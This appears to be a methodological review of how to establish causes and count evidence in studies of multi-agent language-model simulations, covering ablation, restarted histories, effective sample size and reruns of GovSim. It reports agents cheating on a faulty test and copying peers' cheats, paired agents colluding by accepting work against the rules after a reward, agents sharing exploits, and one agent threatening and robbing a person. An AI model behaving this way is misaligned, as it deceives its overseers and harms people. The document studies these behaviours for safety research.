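Vaid decided which networks received warnings, so the drop from 30% to 12% is causal evidence, although it rests on very few networks. Agents in the same network don't count as separate trials because they influence each other. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This is weaker evidence because, after Vaid placed the first cheater, whether an agent saw a cheat depended on what its neighbours did.

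Some agents also cheated without seeing another agent cheat. Only six agents in each network, at most 3% of the 191 live agents, were next to the planted cheater. Since 11% cheated in the first round, at least 8% did so without a cheat in view. Vaid's follow-up suggests that honest teammates' failures were one reason. When agents saw that six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. This is also a kind of peer influence, but it doesn't involve copying a cheat.

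This makes the 2% figure puzzling. If more than 8% of agents with no cheating neighbour cheated in the first round, the average of 2% must include rounds or networks where cheating was rarer. It may include the second problem, where nobody cheated. In that case, some of the gap between 44% and 2% comes from the choice of problem rather than the influence of neighbours.

Contagion generally makes it difficult to measure effects by comparing neighbours. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) explains that many methods assume an agent responds only to what happens to its immediate neighbours. Contagion breaks this assumption because an effect can travel along a chain of agents, which may bias estimates of indirect effects. A researcher can avoid the problem by running pairs of networks that are identical except that only one has a planted cheater, and comparing the total amount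 of cheating in each. Vaid's study lacks this comparison because all 12 of its networks had a planted cheater.

Real incidents are even harder to interpret. Bad behaviour seemed to spread between OpenAI agents after they shared exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that read it may therefore have been the most likely to cheat anyway.

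### Switching off one part at a time

Another way to find a cause is ablation, which means removing one part of the simulation and leaving everything else the same. *The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) used ablation to expose a false result in its own simulator.

The agents in that simulator aren't language models. Each one is a list of probabilities for ten kinds of answer, and "communication" moves each list part of the way towards the group's average. Liu measured how far the lists were from an even spread over the ten answers, and compared this with isolated agents that handled text:

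coupling = average distance in the condition being tested / average distance in the baseline

One module in the simulator made it look as if images caused agents to influence each other more. It added noise and a fixed kind of shift to every agent that handled images. With the module on, image groups averaged 1.40 and text groups averaged 0.84. A value above 1 is supposed to mean that interaction amplified the agents' biases. When Liu switched the module off and kept the same random seeds, the image groups fell to 0.87 and the text groups didn't change.

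Liu also ran image agents that never communicated. With the module on, they scored about 1.5, slightly more than the groups. Running this solo baseline first would have shown that interaction wasn't the cause.

Liu recommends four steps for any claim about group behaviour:

1. Find the module that could produce the behaviour by design.
2. Switch it off and keep everything else fixed, including the random seeds.
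3. Measure again.
4. Report an artifact if the effect disappears, and a possible finding if it remains.

The ablation covers only the numerical simulator. Liu also tested GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and got 1.72 for groups that looked at images and 1.02 for groups that read text. Liu treats this as support for the simulator's original prediction. But the paper reports no result for isolated GPT-4o-mini agents that looked at images, and the simulator's isolated image agents had scored high. The 1.72 may therefore show only that images change a single model's answers. The groups also differed in size, with three agents in the image groups and five in the text groups.

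In a sandbox of language-model agents, researchers could switch off parts such as the shared record, the chat and the ranking of posts. With open models, they can also intervene inside the model. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) blocked agents' attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text, to messages from peers that disagreed with them. This removed 80% of the measured peer effect with Qwen3.5-9B and all of it with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. When the researchers instead blocked an equally long stretch of the agent's own earlier answer as a control, the peer effect grew with Qwen and Gemma, so a missing block of text can't by itself explain the drop. This is good evidence that the content of the messages changed the agents' answers, but it doesn't test whether the senders' identities affected them.

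Removing one part of an experiment can fail to reveal a cause when another part has the same effect, as with instructions in a prompt. In Vaid's experiments, both the labels and the acceptance sentence indicated to agents that cheating would be accepted. With both present, 81 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat. Removing only the labels lowered this to 74, and a researcher who ran only that test would have concluded that approval hardly mattered. Removing only the acceptance sentence lowered it to 68, and in a separate experiment that had neither, 54 agents copied the cheat.

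### Restarting a saved history

Ablation from the start of a run shows what a harmful behaviour needs to begin, but the behaviour may need something different to continue. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) investigated this by saving the histories of agents that had already begun to collude, then restarting from each history several times with one change.

In this experiment, two agents called Alice and Bob each check a piece of code and then judge each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept its partner's work only if it has received the complete log of what the partner did. The logs are at least 2,000 characters long, but each message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject everything. However, each agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the work was right, and accepting usually earns those points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusion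 when both agents accept.

Cahyono saved each history after the two agents had colluded twice and used 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted after the restart.

| Change at the restart | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
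| The reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Accepting costs 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Accepting costs 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude. So the reward was needed to start the collusion, but not to keep it going. Because each history serves as its own comparison, differences between the pairs can't explain this result.

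Memory sustained the collusion, but the part of memory responsible differed between models. Deleting only the past chat ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% for Gemini, and made no difference for DeepSeek. An operator who resets only part of an agent's memory may therefore fail to stop the collusion.

Cahyono also replaced one member of each pair with a new agent. After the reward stopped, the remaining colluder still accepted 73%, 99% or 56% of the time, depending on the model, but the newcomer never did. By then the habit belonged to the individual agent, and it didn't spread through conversation.

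When the reward continued and an old colluder was paired with a newcomer, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Most of this difference may be due to the old colluder's own higher acceptance rate rather than its influence on the newcomer. In pairs where both agents were new, each accepted about 31% of the time, so both would accept in about 10% of episodes if their decisions were independent (0.31 × 0.31). The old colluder accepted 75% of the time, so pairing it with an uninfluenced newcomer would raise this to about 23% (0.75 × 0.31). In fact, both agents accepted in 12% of episodes when both were new and 33% when one was an old colluder. Newcomers accepted 40% of the time beside a colluder, which wasn't significantly more than 31%. Gemini was the only model with which the colluder clearly made the newcomer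 more likely to accept (49% against 22%).

"Collusion" is also a strong word for what these agents did. They faced a rule they could follow only by rejecting good work, and they accepted summaries instead. When Cahyono told them complete logs could now get through and planted faulty code, the colluders accepted the code in only 2 of 135 cases. The experiment is good evidence that a habit can outlast the incentive that created it, but weaker evidence that these agents would cover for bad work.

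Cahyono tried the same replacement test in two simulated markets, and it failed in both. In one, new sellers opened with prices above what a monopolist would charge, so replacing a colluder made prices rise. In the other, sellers whose memories had been wiped read the public record of past trades and matched the old price. A replacement test is informative only if new agents behave well by default and can't learn the old behaviour from anything the researcher didn't reset.

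Restarting could also fill the gap in Vaid's networks by letting a researcher control what agents see even late in the run. The researcher could save a network after the second round and make two copies, leaving a neighbour's cheat in one and replacing it with honest code in the other.

### Tracing the outcome to local causes

Pierucci and colleagues argue that safety researchers should do this kind of work for every collective failure. Lists of possible failures leave out what produces them, and watching a large population usually leaves several explanations open. They propose studying instead the point where one agent's output becomes another's input, a level of analysis they call "agentic microphysics", after the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that power works through many small, local relationships.

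At this level, the possible causes are mostly settings that a designer controls, such as who can write to whom, what each agent can see, who acts first, and what agents remember. If changing one of these settings changes the group's behaviour, the setting is probably part of the cause, and changing it is a possible remedy. A company may be unable to retrain its suppliers' models, but it can hide a leaderboard or delay a message.

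One method has five stages. The researcher picks a risk, writes down local rules that might be enough to produce it, and runs a simulation to see whether it appears. The researcher then uses the same simulation to test remedies, and must check that the results match data from systems in real use. The method is modelled on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on segregation, which showed that mild preferences about neighbours can produce sharply divided cities even if nobody wants them.

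Schelling's example also shows the method's main limit. Mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but so are discriminatory laws, and simulating one can't show which of them divided a particular city. Similarly, a few rules that make simulated merchants fix prices may not be the rules that real merchants follow. The final stage is meant to settle this, but data from real agent populations is scarce, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's remarks about the message board suggest that it can be ambiguous.

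Pierucci and colleagues give the example of a news feed in which agents mostly endorsed the first few items. This only partly supports the larger argument, because the example relies on an unpublished manuscript and the agents had no memory. Also, by their classification, a habit of picking from the top is a risk that arises from how a single agent responds to its environment, not from interaction.

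They also suggest that if changing a setting makes no difference, it probably isn't part of the cause. Vaid's labels show why this inference is risky when another part of the system can have the same effect. In the simulated market, merchants might match prices by reading each other's price lists or by talking in the chat. If the researcher hides the price lists and nothing changes, the merchants may be relying on the chat. Running all four combinations, with each channel on or off, would show whether either one is enough by itself. If prices stay high with both channels off, the merchants are probably reaching the same price independently.

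## How many runs does a claim about a population need?

The unit to count is usually the run, not the agent. Suppose ten merchants share one simulated market and all ten overcharge. If one merchant raised its price and the other nine matched it, there is only one event to explain. In a second run, the same merchant might have cut its price instead, and all ten would have looked honest. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) warns that small changes can cascade into very different outcomes when agents interact, and every agent in a run shares the outcome of its cascade.

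A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent observations that a set of runs is worth:

effective sample size = km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The effective sample size is km/(1 + (m − 1)r), where k is the number of runs, m is the number of agents in each, and r is the correlation within a run, meaning how much more alike two agents from the same run are than two from different runs. It falls from km, the total number of agents, when r is 0 to k, the number of runs, when r is 1. One run of ten agents with r at 0.5 has an effective sample size of 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

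Adding agents to a run adds little information. With the same r, one run of 100 agents is worth just under two independent observations, while ten runs of ten agents are worth about 18. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which treats teams of agents as the same kind of clustered sample, allows r to fall as a team grows, in which case a bigger population would add more information. But measuring r takes more than one run, because r depends on how much runs differ.

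### Forty agents or five runs?

Zheng and colleagues tested whether copies of one model stay independent once they talk. In each run, eight copies of a Qwen model had to divide a budget. Half received a private briefing that favoured one set of priorities, and half received a different briefing. In eight runs, the agents talked in pairs within their own half for 30 rounds. In five paired control runs, the agents got the same briefings but never talked. All the agents answered a ten-item personality questionnaire at the start and the end.

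The questionnaire was unrelated to budgets, yet the answers of agents that talked shifted 0.92 points more than those of the controls, summed over five traits. That is about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. With a second budget problem, the difference was 0.91 points. But neither shift was significantly larger than the one that followed private writing.

Eight agents can all change their answers without influencing each other, so a shift doesn't establish dependence either. The within-run correlation of the shifts was −0.08 and 0.03 in the two sets of runs with conversation, and 0.13 and 0.04 in the two without. At the highest correlation, 0.13, the 40 agents in five runs were equivalent to 21 independent agents, which makes an error bar about 38% wider, even though those agents had never talked. These estimates are rough because they rest on few runs, and combining two halves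 with different briefings may hide similarity within each half. Still, they don't show that conversation made the questionnaire answers depend on one another.

The evidence of dependence between agents is better for the topic they discussed. Agents in the same half described their positions in increasingly similar words over the rounds, while agents that wrote alone did not. Some of this similarity is just shared vocabulary.

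In one of the study's side experiments, which had three runs per condition, counting each agent as one observation gave a p-value of about 0.00000006, while counting each run as one observation gave 0.10. This comparison exaggerates the problem a little, because 0.10 is the lowest value the run-level test can produce with three runs per condition. An ordinary t-test on the six run averages gives between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on whether it assumes that both conditions vary equally, but three runs per condition are too few to check the test's assumptions.

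Zheng and colleagues point out that researchers have calculated error bars for simulated social networks from the posts and comments in a single run. Such error bars may describe that run well, but they are little help in predicting the results of another run. Nobody has yet reanalyzed a large set of published simulations counting each run as one observation, so we don't know how many of their findings would hold up.

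### Three runs or four?

Some outcomes, such as the collapse of a town, can happen only once per run, which makes counting them simple. Suppose every run collapses under one condition and none does under the other. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the collapses at least that unevenly. With three runs per condition, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs collapse. Two of these are this extreme (all in one condition or all in the other), so p is 2/20, or 0.1.

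| Runs per condition | Collapses in each condition | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 and 0 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 3 and 0 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 5 and 0 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 4 and 0 | 0.048 |

Four runs per condition are enough to pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but only if every run in one condition survives and every run in the other collapses. Most effects are much smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 50% to 75%, a researcher needs roughly 60 runs per condition.

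Rehm used 40 runs per condition to test whether laws help agents survive. The runs came from only eight models, and runs on the same model resemble each other, so the sample is closer to eight observations than 40 for judging whether laws help language-model agents in general. When fish were plentiful, laws helped five of the models, hurt one and made no difference to two. A simple sign test on the models gives a p-value of about 0.22.

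Rare disasters take the most runs to detect. If a market collapses in one of every 100 runs on average, a researcher needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

### Long runs and short ones

Four 15-day runs of each of Emergence AI's five towns would take 300 town-days. Running them in parallel would save time but would not reduce the model fees.

GovSim, the fishing simulation, is far cheaper. A run of 12 simulated months took Piatti and colleagues about four hours on their own hardware. In April 2024, they estimated model fees of $0.30 to $30 per run, depending on the model. By January 2025, a run with GPT-4o cost about $2.40, so 40 runs would have cost less than $100.

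For most claims about populations, many short runs are better than a few long ones, but detecting harm that builds up slowly takes long runs. Kade, the Claude agent that threatened and robbed an arsonist, did so on day 10, so a hundred two-day runs would have missed it. Restarts from one saved run can't replace separate long runs, because they all share a history. Fifty restarts from one history are good evidence about what would happen next in that town but poor evidence about towns in general, so it is better to restart from several histories.

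Repeated runs can also be too similar to count separately. When Zheng and colleagues set the model to always choose its most likely next word, three separate control runs gave identical budget answers, so together they provide no more evidence than one run.

### Running GovSim again

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the GovSim work. They reran the fishing version with eight of the original models, most of them the exact same releases, and repeated a test in which the prompt tells agents how much everyone can take before the stock shrinks. The table shows how many runs lasted all 12 months.

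| Model | Original, plain prompt | Rerun, plain prompt | Original, with the limit | Rerun, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not reported | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
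| Llama-2-13B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |

With the plain prompt, every model passed or failed as before. With the limit in the prompt, Llama-3-8B went from one success in five runs to three in three. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time.

One of the finer measurements didn't replicate. The share of catches above the sustainable level was 21% for Llama-3-8B in the original and 87% in the rerun, with similar jumps for other weak models. Curvo and colleagues don't explain the difference. They had to repair the published code, which had outdated dependencies and broken set-up files, so the measure may have changed.

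The rerun is good evidence that the main fishing result wasn't a fluke or a coding error. It is weaker evidence that large models cooperate sustainably, because fishing was the setting where they did best. In the original study, GPT-4-turbo saved the lake every time, but it never saved the pasture and saved the river only once in five runs. Curvo and colleagues left out the pasture and river settings because of the cost.

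A later attempt shows that a rebuilt sandbox can easily go wrong. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt the naming game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two names, M and Q, and ran eight versions 20 times each. In their closest reconstruction, populations settled on M in seven of the 20 runs. Six of the variants changed details such as the format of the agents' memory, and their results stayed within the range of chance.

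The remaining variant left out the original prompt's instruction to predict a player's move as an outside observer and addressed the model as the player instead. All 20 populations settled on M, about three times faster. The instruction is in the original paper, but someone writing a naming game from scratch could easily miss it.

The model and its settings differed from the original, so this wasn't an exact replication. It also didn't clearly reproduce collective bias. The agents picked M as their first move 68% of the time, but a result of seven in 20 populations is compatible with a true rate from 18% to 57%, a range that includes 50%.

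### What a rerun needs

Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations and looked for details that another team would have to guess. In 77% of cases, they couldn't determine how the software built the prompts or turned the model's text into actions. No paper fully specified its main call to the model. To repeat a run, another team needs:

- the complete prompts, including how the scaffold turns memories into text and in what order
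- the exact model version, the provider, the access date and the settings that control randomness
- the code, with the versions of any libraries it uses, and the order in which agents act
- the rules for reading the model's replies, and what happens when a reply makes no sense
- the random seeds, the number of runs, and whether the error bars count runs or agents
- the full logs

The rule for handling bad replies is easy to forget. Hansen and colleagues recorded about three errors per run in their energy economy, and each time the software substituted a fallback action that no agent had chosen. In the rebuilt naming game, under 1% of replies had such errors, and changing the rule made no difference.

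*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard configuration that describes the environment, agents, simulation engine and measurements separately. This would make omissions easier to spot.

Even a complete record of a run doesn't guarantee that researchers can reproduce it. A seed fixes the random choices in the researcher's code, but not those on a company's servers. Piatti and colleagues found some randomness remained even after they turned it off in the model's settings. Companies also retire models. Emergence AI released its prompts, settings and logs, and names the closest available successor when a model disappears, but running the simulated town on a successor is a new experiment. The live news and weather used in the town won't recur either, although researchers can switch them off.

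A model can even change during a study. For one of the additional models that Zheng and colleagues tested, the provider's label was "deepseek-chat" in the runs with conversation and "deepseek-v4-flash" in the runs without. They can't tell which versions they used, so some of the measured effect of conversation may come from a change of model. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a downloadable model and keeping the file. When an exact repeat is impossible, others can still use the logs to check the count of crimes.

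### Changing the model, the wording and the world

Repeating a run unchanged shows only how much the results vary by chance. If a prompt causes merchants to fix prices, a thousand runs will measure the price-fixing very precisely, but it will still be an artifact of the prompt. Curvo and colleagues therefore did more than repeat the original.

Changing the wording tests whether the result depends on how the researcher described the situation. With the instructions in Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 agents still kept the lake from collapsing for 12 months, but they caught 86 tons each instead of 119. GPT-4o's lake lasted 11 months instead of 12. The broad result held, but the evidence is weak because the paper doesn't report the spread between runs for this test.

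Repeating a simulation with another model shows whether the result is specific to one company's model. When all five agents ran on the same model, the lake survived with both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo. When one of the five was a GPT-4o-mini agent, the lake survived every run if the other four were DeepSeek-V3, but collapsed every time, after about four months, if they were GPT-4-turbo. Two models that seem equally safe when run only with their own copies may therefore produce different outcomes when another agent takes too much. But there were apparently only three runs of each mixed group, so the difference between them has a p-value of 0.10.

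Changing the simulated world tests whether the explanation is right. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a mathematically equivalent problem in which trash piles up in a shared house. Eight models whose lake always collapsed also played this version, and five of them kept the house habitable in every run. The researchers suggest that agents try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler possible explanation is that an agent that tends to name large numbers will empty a lake but also clear a lot of trash. Under either explanation, collapse in the lake doesn't show that these models can't manage a shared resource.

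The original GovSim data give a similar reason for caution. Fewer groups survived when a greedy newcomer joined, but all five groups sharing a lake survived with the newcomer. The whole drop came from the pasture and the river, where the number of surviving groups fell from three to zero.

A researcher studying the simulated merchants could test two models, two wordings and two kinds of market, which makes eight combinations. Running each combination five times with live rivals and five times with merchants trading alone would take 80 runs. If the merchants overcharge more with live rivals in all eight combinations, chance is an unlikely explanation, because with no real effect all eight differences would be in the same direction only about once in 128 tries. If they do so only in the four combinations that use one of the models, the claim should be limited to that model.
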